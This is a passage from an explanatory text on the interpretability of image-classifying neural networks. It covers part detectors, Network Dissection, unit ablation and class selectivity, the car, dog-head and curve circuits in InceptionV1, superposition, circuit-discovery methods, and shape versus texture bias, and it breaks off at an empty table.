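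The researchers then measured which filters the network relied on. They set one filter's feature map to zero and recorded how far the score for the correct object fell, averaged over all pictures of that object. A filter counted as discriminative if the fall was more than two standard deviations, calculated over all 256 filters. On average 9 filters per kind of object passed, and 40% of these, about 4, also responded to a part. Combining these percentages gives approximate counts for an average kind of object:

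| | Discriminative | Not discriminative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to a nameable part | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Does not | 5 | 233 | 238 |
| Total | 9 | 247 | 256 |

A filter that responds to a part is about ten times as likely to be discriminative as one that doesn't (4 of 18 against 5 of 238). But most part filters have no clear effect when removed individually, and five of the nine discriminative filters don't respond to a nameable part. About three of those five respond consistently to something else, usually a piece of a part or several parts together.

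The nine filters have a large effect as a group. Switching them all off lowered the average score from 69.2 to 20.6, while switching off the other 247 lowered it only to 40.4.

These counts also help explain why people who browse filters tend to see too many part detectors. One reason is that they look only at a filter's top few pictures. When experts judged from ten pictures, 59 of the 105 parts emerged, compared with 34 when every picture and every false detection counted. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that people also look mainly at discriminative filters, which are more often part detectors. This second reason fits Zeiler and Fergus less well, since they displayed a random subset of feature maps.

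To test whether networks learn the parts that are most useful for the task, the researchers blacked out each part in the pictures and measured the drop in the object's score. Parts that caused larger drops tended to have better detectors, with a correlation of 0.65. However, blacking out a larger part removes more of the picture, and the correlation between a part's size and the drop was 0.87. Size alone could account for much of the link between the drop and the quality of the detector.

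### Detectors for things without a label

In 2014, Bolei Zhou and others reported in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* that networks trained on scenes have many more detectors for whole objects than for parts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure. Three people each wrote a short phrase for a unit after looking at the image patches that activated it most, and raters then judged whether the chosen phrase was valid. The network was an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene, with labels such as kitchen and coast but none for the objects in them. In its last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units had a valid description. Of these, 114 detected objects, such as beds and cars, and only 16 detected parts.

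The figure of 194 is not comparable with the 18 filters per object that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found. The raters accepted any theme, including colours, and saw each unit's strongest patches overall rather than its strongest within one kind of object.

Such ratings take too long for networks with thousands of units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection* (2017), replaced them with a calculation. They combined several collections of photographs into one with 1,197 labelled concepts, from colours and textures to parts and objects, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit $k$, they chose a threshold that its activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in the collection. The positions above the threshold form a mask $M_k$, which they compared with the positions $L_c$ labelled with concept $c$:

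$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

The sums run over the images. The numerator counts the positions in both the mask and the label, and the denominator counts those in at least one of them. A unit counts as a detector for the concept it scores highest on, if that score is above 0.04.

Suppose the collection has a million positions, so the mask has 5,000. If annotators labelled 4,000 positions "ear" and 600 of these are in the mask, the denominator is 5,000 + 4,000 − 600 = 8,400 and the score is 600/8,400 = 0.071. The unit counts as an ear detector, although only 12% of its mask is labelled "ear".

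The same rule can exclude detectors of very small parts. If a label covers just 200 positions and all of them are in the mask, the score is 200/5,000 = 0.04, which is not enough. The number of detectors therefore depends heavily on the threshold, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge, though they found that changing it does not change how networks rank. Raters judged 71% of the automatic labels in the last layer to be good descriptions, compared with 91% of the labels written by people.

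When the method's label differs from the human description, the difference is often in how abstract the feature is. In AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the method labelled one unit "dotted", a texture, while the human description referred to noses. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further to classify scenes. A unit that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls. Of the 117 units that changed concept, 96 switched to one with a similar shape, texture or colour, and only 13 switched to a similar type of object. Simple features like these may therefore explain much of the response of a unit with a label such as "dog".

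### Are single units the right place to look?

Training doesn't require each feature to have its own unit. Suppose a layer has an ear unit with activation $e$ and a wheel unit with activation $w$. An engineer could replace them with two units that give $(e+w)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(e-w)/\sqrt{2}$. Both would respond to ears and to wheels, so neither would have a simple name. The next layer could still recover $e$ and $w$ by adding and subtracting, leaving the network's answers unchanged.

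Bau and colleagues made this kind of change, called a rotation, to all 256 units of a layer at once, and the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In the longer version of the work, Zhou and colleagues also retrained the layers above the rotated one from scratch. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. Ordinary training therefore tends to align nameable features with single units more than chance would. But a network could hold the same information and be just as accurate with almost no nameable units, so a low count of part detectors doesn't show that the information about parts is missing.

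In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) looked for parts in patterns of activation across many units. They used VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network than AlexNet, trained on ImageNet. At each position in a layer, the activations of all the filters form a list of numbers called the population response. A filter that responds to circles and another that responds to black rubber are each poor wheel detectors, but high activations in both at the same position are good evidence of a wheel.

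The method has four steps.

1. Collect population responses from many pictures of one kind of object, such as cars.
2. Scale each list of numbers to the same length, so that only the proportions between the activations matter.
3. Group similar lists into clusters. Cars gave 176 clusters after the merging of near-duplicates.
4. Use each cluster as a detector: the closer a new population response is to the cluster's centre, the stronger the detection.

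Wang and colleagues had people mark 35 parts on pictures of cars, and compared the best cluster for each part with the best single filter. The clusters had a mean average precision of 0.53, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the single filters 0.36. Clusters also did better on the other kinds of vehicle with available results, for example 0.67 against 0.53 on motorbikes. The researchers estimate that about 70% of the clusters have image patches that look alike, compared with about 30% of the filters.

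The true advantage may be smaller. The team defined each marked part as one visual pattern seen from one side, which suits a method that groups similar-looking patches. The car scores were closer, at 0.45 and 0.38, on an older set of markings made for another purpose. Many clusters also responded to two or three parts that look alike, such as side windows and front windows. All the objects were vehicles, so the experiment included no eyes or ears.

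Still, the groups of filters that the genetic algorithm found also suggest that a part often has no filter of its own but does have a recognisable pattern of activation over many filters. Later work replaces the clusters with directions found by sparse autoencoders. Identifying parts accurately from these patterns shows only that the information is present, since the layers above may not use it in that form.

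### Switching off the snow detector

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed evidence that a network uses its nameable units. The researchers applied a version of Network Dissection to a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, and found that units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One of the layer's 512 units detects aeroplanes, although "aeroplane" was not a training label. A threshold on this unit's activation separated ImageNet's airliners and warplanes from all other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

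To find out which units matter for a scene, the researchers switched off each unit by forcing its output to zero, without retraining the network. They then measured how well the network could still tell that scene from all the others, in a balanced test where guessing gives 50%. They ranked the units by how much accuracy fell on training pictures without them, then switched off whole groups and tested the network on new pictures. The results for ski resorts were as follows.

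| Units switched off | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four units most important for recognising ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without the top 20 units, the network can barely recognise a ski resort, but it classifies scenes in general almost as well as before. With only those 20 units left, it still recognises ski resorts but fails at nearly everything else. The pattern holds for the other scenes too. Switching off a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while switching off the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

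Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much damage removing them caused and only then looked at what the units detect, so the sensible names are not a result of picking units that had them. They also found that units important to many scenes tended to match concepts better than units important to one scene or none.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion without switching off any units. The researchers altered photographs by amounts too small for people to notice, so that the network misclassified them. In one case, the network labelled a ski resort as a bedroom. The activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree detectors fell, and detectors for beds, sofas and people's heads became active in parts of the picture that showed none of these. Across 1,000 altered pictures, the units whose activations changed most were those the researchers had found, by switching units off, to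 be important to the old and the new label.

Most of these detectors respond to objects within scenes. The nearest equivalent for parts within objects is the removal test by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, in which fewer than half of the important filters responded to a part.

### Evidence that selective units are no more important

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, came to a very different conclusion about units that are easy to interpret. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class. If $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class, and $\mu_{-max}$ its average activation on all the others, its class selectivity is

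$$\frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

A unit with an average activation of 3 on Samoyeds and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Selectivity is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes.

Researchers switched off units one at a time in three networks and measured how much the error on test pictures rose. If a network relies mainly on selective units, switching those off should raise the error most. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in error was 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. This negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. In a network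 trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others.

Morcos and colleagues also found that losing units did more damage to networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels than to networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same pictures, the five that did best on new pictures withstood the loss of units better than the five that did worst. The researchers concluded that networks that generalise well depend less on single units, and that computing pictures of what single units respond to may be misleading.

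Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, fits this account because it reduced class selectivity and made networks more robust to ablation. In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues had independently found that the technique greatly reduces the number of nameable units, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

Switching units off in a finished network cannot show whether it needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They added a term to the error that rewards or penalises the average selectivity of the units:

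$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

A negative $\alpha$ discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them. On CIFAR-10, a negative $\alpha$ reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by only about 2%. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, discouraging selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. Encouraging selectivity made every network worse.

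Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the networks had kept their selectivity in combinations of units, as in the rotation example, and found that it had fallen there too. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that, in a follow-up study, less selective networks were also more robust to naturalistic corruptions of their input. The paper says that class selectivity in single units may be a "red herring" for understanding networks.

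### How both can be right

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. An average over all classes hides damage to one of them. If switching off a unit cut accuracy on one of 365 scene classes from 80% to zero, overall accuracy would fall by only 80/365, or about 0.2 percentage points. Zhou et al. (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that switching off any one unit left overall accuracy intact but significantly reduced accuracy on specific classes. Leavitt and Morcos point out that, in that study, the damaged class was not always the one the unit preferred, and other classes often improved enough to make up for the loss. Averaging explains less of the result on CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test set.

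A perfect part detector can also have only modest class selectivity. Suppose four of ten classes are animals with ears, and an ear unit has an average activation of 1 on those four and 0 on the other six. Its highest class average is 1 and its average over the other nine classes is 3/9, so its selectivity is (1 − 0.33)/(1 + 0.33) = 0.5. A unit that responds to only one class would score 1, even if it detects no describable feature. The snow detector is like the ear unit, because snow occurs in several kinds of scene. Morcos and colleagues say they did not measure selectivity for features, so their results do not contradict the finding that units with a clear concept tend to be important to many scenes.

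Removing one unit at a time can also miss the importance of units that compensate for each other. Leavitt and Morcos report that Amjad and others (2018) confirmed the earlier results for single ablations, but when they removed more and more units together, they found signs that selective units are useful.

The training experiments show that a network can work without class-selective units, but they leave open whether ordinary networks rely on them. The experiments also penalised preference for a class, so a network could avoid the penalty and still have ear detectors, provided the ears belonged to several classes.

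The critics are right that a unit's clear name is poor evidence that the unit matters. When the researchers switched off the 18 part filters counted in AlexNet one at a time, 14 had no clear effect. Anyone who claims that a network relies on a unit has to test that unit, preferably class by class and together with any others that detect the same thing.

### What ablation cannot separate

As with the toy dog classifiers, switching off a unit does not show whether the network counts features or checks their arrangement. A network that adds up the evidence for snow, mountains, houses and trees would give a lower ski resort score without its snow detector, and so would a network that requires snow on the mountain and houses below it. Setting the whole feature map to zero removes information about both whether snow is present and where it is.

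If two sets of units contribute separately to a score, switching off both should lower it by the sum of the separate drops. In AlexNet, switching off the nine discriminative filters lowered the score by 48.6, and switching off the rest lowered it by 28.8. These drops add up to 77.4, which is more than the original score of 69.2, so the two sets must depend on each other in some way unless the score could fall below zero. This dependence could be due to the cut-offs in the layers above, and it is compatible with many different rules.

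The size of an effect also depends on the value that replaces a unit's activation. Morcos and colleagues found that holding units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero.

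## The dog-head and car circuits of InceptionV1

Unlike ablation, examining the weights between units can show whether a network uses the positions of parts or only counts them. Each weight in a convolutional network applies to a particular relative position, so if a car detector depends on where a wheel is, the weights from the wheel detector to the car detector must vary with position.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) read the weights of InceptionV1 to find circuits, which are sets of features and the weights that connect them. A weight means little until we know what the units it connects respond to, so the work on circuits followed thousands of hours of studying individual units with tools that included feature visualization and photographs.

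### Excites here, inhibits there

A 5-by-5 filter connects one channel to another with 25 weights, one for each position. When the earlier feature is active at a position, a positive weight there excites the later unit (raises its activation) and a negative weight inhibits it (lowers its activation).

Suppose a car unit has a 3-by-3 filter and takes input from a window detector and a wheel detector. The weights in this table are invented, and each applies to a whole row of the filter.

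| Position in the filter | Weight on windows | Weight on wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | +1 | −1 |
| Middle row | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom row | −1 | +1 |

For a picture of a car, the window detector gives 0.9 at one position in the top row and the wheel detector gives 0.8 at one position in the bottom row. If the constant is −0.5, the car unit's activation is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.2. For the same car upside down, the total is −0.9 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −2.2, which the cut-off changes to 0. A unit that only counted parts would have a weight of +1 everywhere and give 1.2 for both pictures.

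The weights in *Zoom In* are slightly simplified. Many connections in InceptionV1 pass through an intermediate step that reduces the number of channels before the network applies the larger filter. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together, which ignores the cut-off at zero between them.

### Windows above, wheels below

The car detector is in mixed4c, a layer somewhat past the middle of the network. Olah and colleagues found that it responds to windows at the top of its filter and wheels at the bottom. It therefore does more than count parts, because a wheel's effect depends on where it is.

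The car unit still just adds up its weighted inputs. In the invented example, wheels in the right place without any windows give 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the unit responds weakly to half a car. With a constant of −1, the wheels alone would give nothing and the whole car would give 0.7. The same layout of weights can therefore make the unit respond more strongly to the full arrangement or respond only to it, depending on the constant and on how strong the part activations usually are. Olah and colleagues report that some circuits in InceptionV1 implement simple logic such as AND and OR, but we can't tell from the positions of the car weights whether this circuit is one of them.

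The description is also only as good as the names of the earlier units, since a "wheel" unit might respond to any dark disc.

### Two pathways for dog heads

The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 spans four layers. It has separate units for heads facing left and heads facing right, which form two mirrored pathways over three layers. At each step, the units in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other. Later units have positive weights from both pathways, so they respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced this structure, because a network could detect dog heads at any angle more simply, by responding to a jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

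Position also matters within the pathways. Some units respond to a head with a neck, but the head excites them only when it is on the side the animal is facing. Where the pathways merge, the positive weights extend from the centre in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, which lets the snouts converge on the same point.

A simplified version shows what the inhibition does. Let $l$ be the evidence for a left-facing head and $r$ the evidence for a right-facing one, and suppose that each pathway subtracts the other at full strength:

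$$L = \max(0,\; l - r), \qquad R = \max(0,\; r - l), \qquad H = L + R$$

A clear left-facing head, with $l = 0.9$ and $r = 0.1$, gives $H = 0.8$. A jumble of dog parts might fit both directions equally well, with $l = r = 0.7$, which gives $H = 0$. A unit that just added $l$ and $r$ would give 1.0 for the head and 1.4 for the jumble. Olah and colleagues say the real circuit has some properties of XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

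A dog facing the camera might also fit both directions equally, and the simplified circuit would miss it. Olah and colleagues mention that in the real network, parts of heads also influence the later detectors more directly, bypassing the left and right pathways. This matters for the question of reasoning because, if the direct route carries most of the evidence, the later detectors could still respond to a jumble of head parts. The weights show that both routes exist, but measuring how much each contributes on photographs requires an experiment.

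In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk, Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This is more informative than an ordinary ablation because the circuit can be used to predict which pictures the network should get wrong. A network that counted dog parts in any arrangement would not need a unit whose removal affects one direction in particular. But the experiment removed only one unit, and it shows that the pathway contributes to the answer, not that the network would reject a shuffled head.

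### A car feature among the dog detectors

InceptionV1 has a unit for cars in layer mixed4c. In the next layer, the weights spread the car feature over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than passing it to another car unit. These units are polysemantic, like the unit for cats, foxes and cars in *Feature Visualization*. The computed pictures for that unit contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not a subtle property that all three share.

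Olah and colleagues use the term superposition for spreading a feature across units that also detect other features. They believe it lets a network represent more features than it has units. For example, suppose units A, B and C each detect a different kind of dog, and a photograph usually shows only one kind. A car adds 0.6 to each unit's output. In the next layer, a unit for dog A computes A − B − C, and a car unit computes A + B + C − 1.2. Both output zero if the result is negative.

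| Picture | A | B | C | Later unit for dog A | Later car unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Dog A and a car together | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Three units represent four features, and the next layer separates them correctly as long as dogs and cars don't appear in the same place. When they do, the dog signal weakens and the car signal strengthens, which does little harm if such photographs are rare.

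In the car circuit, the network has a clean car detector before it mixes cars with dogs in the same units. This is evidence, at least here, against the idea that mixed units form because a network has trouble telling two things apart. Mixing also affects the counts of part detectors, because a method that gives each unit one label would list these units as dog detectors and miss the cars. Switching one of them off might damage the recognition of both.

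Superposition also makes weights harder to read. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected units have five meanings each, their connection amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. The account of the car circuit is therefore clearest at mixed4c, which is still several layers before the network outputs a label.

### Ten units that detect curves

Wheels and snouts are complicated, so a sceptic can always doubt that a unit responds to what its name suggests. Curves are easier to test because they are simple enough to draw. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in mixed3b, an early layer, that each respond to curves at a different angle.

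*Zoom In* lists seven kinds of evidence that these units detect curves. Images computed to activate them show curves, and the photographs that strongly activate them contain curves at the expected angle. Drawn curves activate them too. When the researchers rotate a photograph, one unit's activation fades as the next one's rises. The incoming weights form an understandable procedure for detecting curves, and the units that take input from the curve detectors respond to curved things such as circles and spirals. Finally, hand-written weights can largely reproduce the detectors' behaviour.

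Each curve unit has positive weights from simpler curve detectors of a similar angle in the previous layer, and these weights lie along the arc of the curve. Its weights from detectors of the opposite angle are negative along the same arc. Across curve units, this pattern rotates with the angle of the curve.

The most demanding check on photographs was of a unit called 3b:379. Without seeing the unit's activations, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves at a very different angle, and images without a curve. When the unit responded strongly, the picture nearly always contained a suitable curve. But the unit was active in only 11% of cases, and then usually weakly. It seemed to respond weakly or not at all to most of the images that Cammarata labelled as curves.

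To decide how much the weak responses matter, the researchers multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs, which gives that level's share of the unit's average output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that output. *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. Cammarata had begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, which made faint ones hard to judge. When the researchers traced the unit's activation back to the previous layer, they found subtle curves in many of the supposed misfires. This explanation is plausible but somewhat circular, since it uses the network's own features to overrule the person who was supposed to check them.

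Testing the unit with drawn curves avoids the labelling problem. The most effective curves raised its activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, and changing their colour or brightness made little difference. However, barely perceptible changes in angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The unit therefore responds less consistently than a person would, even though people have a name for the feature it detects.

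### Writing the weights by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then used what they had learned to build curve detectors without training. A small Python program set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers. Edge detectors feed detectors for rough lines, these feed detectors for lines and early curves, and those feed the final curve detectors. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but many units are rotated copies of one another, so a person needs to understand far fewer patterns.

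The team compared the two networks by measuring how their curve units responded to drawn curves. The hand-written units approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and angles, but handled colours and textures less well. A harder test than comparing activations on drawings would be to put the hand-written units into InceptionV1 and measure how well it classifies photographs.

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) compares the work to that of biologists, who explain a mechanism by taking it apart, working out what each part does and sometimes rebuilding it from that knowledge. Rabiza takes the match in behaviour as a sign that the researchers divided up the circuit correctly. Matching behaviour alone would show only that their procedure is sufficient to produce it, because different sets of weights can compute nearly the same thing. The case is stronger here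 because the researchers first worked out the procedure from InceptionV1's weights. However, Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

No comparable reconstruction supports the car or dog-head circuits. The evidence for them is the layout of the weights, the pictures of what the units respond to, and the experiment with right-facing animals. The curve work makes it more believable that people can interpret weights correctly, but it doesn't test whether particular units detect wheels or snouts.

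### Three claims and their standing

Olah and colleagues used these examples to support three claims, which they called speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the units in a layer, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
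3. Analogous features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. This is the universality claim.

The claim about features concerns directions, so the evidence against single units doesn't refute it. Later work on the curve detectors, the best-studied family of features in the network, favours directions over units. The ten units leave gaps between their angles, which Cammarata and colleagues explained partly by other units that respond to curves at two angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports using sparse autoencoders to search for directions. Some of the directions closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to curves at angles where no unit did.

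The examples show that some circuits are readable, but nobody can infer from a few good cases how much of a network consists of such circuits.

Universality had the weakest support, and Olah and colleagues called their own evidence anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and the residual network ResNetV2-50. The same networks had detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse patterns, which can mark the edge of a sharp object against a blurred background. A few low-level features also appeared in networks trained on scenes. This evidence does not cover detectors for eyes, ears or wheels. Correlated activations would not be enough to show that different networks share those detectors, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies could agree on most photographs while responding to different things. To show that circuits are universal, researchers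 would have to find the same features over several layers of several networks, and then the same pattern of weights connecting those features.

Olah and colleagues say that circuit research could continue even if universality were false, but each network would then have to be studied separately. A finding about dog heads in InceptionV1 would then reveal little about how a newer classifier recognises a dog.

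### Three thousand units out of ten thousand

In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. The share in the later layers, where the network combines wheel and window detectors into car detectors, must then be below 30%. Olah and colleagues picked the car and dog-head circuits as illustrations, so these circuits may be much tidier than average. They had expected something messy and were surprised by how orderly the weights were. This is some evidence that orderly circuits aren't rare, but it doesn't show how common they are.

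The choice of connections within a circuit is open to a similar objection. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) asks what justifies the connections in the diagram of the car circuit, and how much of the car unit's behaviour would remain if the network had only those connections. The diagram also explains car detection by wheel detection, which leaves wheel detection in the previous layer to be explained. The account of the curve circuit is more satisfying because it goes all the way down to edges.

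Rabiza discusses a philosophical version of this worry, Creel's (2020) argument that a map of a program's components is not enough when they are tiny, simple and numerous, as the units of a deep network are. Rabiza answers that circuits and patterns of activation give researchers larger components to work with. This seems right for the curve detectors, since one compact description covers ten units and their inputs. It is unsettled whether the later layers also divide into a manageable number of components, and superposition is a reason to doubt that they do.

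*Zoom In* also doesn't test the car unit on an upside-down car, or the dog-head units on a head with the eyes and snout swapped. The weights give reason to predict that these units would respond less to such pictures, but not that the label would change, because fur, tyre texture or the direct routes to the head detectors might be enough to produce the same label.

### Finding circuits automatically

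Reading circuits by hand is slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* therefore automates the choice of connections by pruning the network down to a circuit for a chosen feature, and measures how well the feature is preserved at different circuit sizes. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* instead describes small circuits for whole categories. Some of these shared less than 1% of their circuitry and others more than 99%, so a network may process certain categories almost separately and others almost identically. One hypothesis in the paper, which fits the mirrored dog pathways, is that the full network needs inhibition to resolve competition between interfering pathways.

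More recent methods work on newer networks or in finer detail. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) start from one photograph and extract many small circuits from a ResNet-50, using a score for how strongly units are connected. They found 20 circuits for one photograph. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) introduces Vi-CD, which selects individual connections in vision transformers. Vi-CD compares the network's activations on a photograph with those on a corrupted copy, where a program has painted over some of the content. It then replaces activations with those from the corrupted copy, one step at a time, to find the connections that matter for the output.

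The usual measure of how much behaviour a circuit explains is its faithfulness. In a common version, $s_M$ is the full network's score for the right answer, $s_C$ is the score with only the circuit working, and $s_0$ is the score with everything disabled:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{s_C - s_0}{s_M - s_0}$$

If the full network scores 12, the disabled network 2 and the circuit 10, the circuit's faithfulness is 8/10, or 0.8. A circuit that scored 13 would have a faithfulness of 1.1. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* notes that values above 1 occur, and leaving out units that inhibit the right answer can produce them. Reading faithfulness as a percentage of behaviour explained is therefore misleading. Faithfulness also depends on how many connections the circuit keeps, so no single value describes vision models in general. Vi-CD's circuits reportedly preserve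 performance with a small fraction of the connections and are up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* argues that high faithfulness doesn't guarantee that a circuit reflects what happens inside the network. The same is true of completeness, which measures how necessary the circuit is, because both measures depend only on the final output. The paper therefore adds a measure of causality within the circuit. Choosing connections instead of ranking units one by one improved both faithfulness and causality.

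Work outside vision gives further reason for caution. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the circuit a program finds varies with how researchers divide the network into components, select connections and measure faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size found by the same method on benchmark tasks. The circuit that scored higher on faithfulness sometimes performed worse on new inputs than another the method had already found.

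A circuit that counts wheels and one that requires them to be below the windows could also have the same faithfulness on ordinary photographs, so researchers still have to work out what the selected connections compute. This is harder in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network, because self-attention recalculates the weights between patches for every picture.

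## Shape, texture and the arrangement of parts

Researchers alter pictures to see which changes make a network label them differently, something they can't learn by reading a circuit's weights. They don't need access to the network's units, so they can give people the same test.

The altered pictures separate three cues. Texture is a repetitive, fine-grained surface pattern, such as fur. Local shape is the form of small pieces of an object, such as the outline of an ear. Global shape is the form of the whole object, including how its pieces are arranged.

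### A cat with an elephant's skin

A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a cat could be using the cat's outline, its fur or both. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made pictures whose shape and texture come from different objects. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. Their best-known example has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* also describes a bear made up of aluminium cans and an aeroplane filled with clock faces.

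Each of these cue-conflict pictures has two defensible labels. The usual summary is the shape bias, which leaves out answers that match neither cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

Geirhos and colleagues ran nine experiments comparing people with convolutional networks. When an image's shape and texture matched different objects, people chose the shape about 95% of the time, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025), while standard networks such as ResNet-50 typically choose the texture in 70% to 80% of trials. Children aged four to six choose the shape 88% of the time, which *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses as the lower bound of the human range.

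This result was hard to reconcile with the textbook account, in which a network combines edges into parts and parts into objects. If elephant skin affects the classification more than the whole outline of a cat does, the network may contain ear detectors that have little effect on its output.

### Problems with the conflict pictures

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the experiment favoured texture for networks and shape for people. They have three complaints about how it was done:

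- Style transfer copies more than texture. It also brings over colours and bits of outline, so an answer that counts as "texture" may be due to local shape.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object. A convolutional network pools evidence from all positions, so it receives much more evidence for the texture's label.
- Participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouettes of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

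Doshi and colleagues have evidence for the complaint about the background. They tested 86 networks on a version of the pictures with the texture removed from everything outside the object. Without any change to the networks, shape bias rose consistently and substantially, by as much as it does when researchers train networks on pictures with misleading textures. Some of the original texture bias therefore came from the amount of texture in the pictures.

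The shape bias is also a ratio, so it can rise without any improvement in recognising shapes. Suppose a network gives 240 shape answers, 560 texture answers and 400 others on 1,200 pictures. Its shape bias is 240/(240 + 560) = 0.3. If a change in training makes it worse at recognising textures, so that it still gives 240 shape answers but only 160 texture answers and 800 others, its shape bias rises to 240/(240 + 160) = 0.6.

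Burgert and colleagues' more basic objection is that preferring one cue when two conflict is different from relying on either. Suppose a cat's outline adds 3 to a network's score for "cat", cat fur adds 4 to the same score, and elephant skin adds 4 to the score for "elephant". The network classifies a cat with an elephant's skin as "elephant", by 4 to 3. If all its cues have these strengths, it follows texture in every conflict, and its shape bias is 0. An ordinary cat scores 7 for "cat". Without the fur, it still scores 3 and no other label has any evidence in its favour, so the network loses no accuracy when texture is removed.

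### Taking away one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues therefore measured reliance by weakening one cue and recording how much accuracy remained. They chose 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and altered them in four ways:

1. To weaken texture, they smoothed fine detail with a filter that mostly leaves edges sharp.
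2. To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the nine pieces, each about 75 pixels wide.
3. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose 36 pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
4. To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise. They then chose its category from written names instead of silhouettes. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each kept.

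| | Texture smoothed | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
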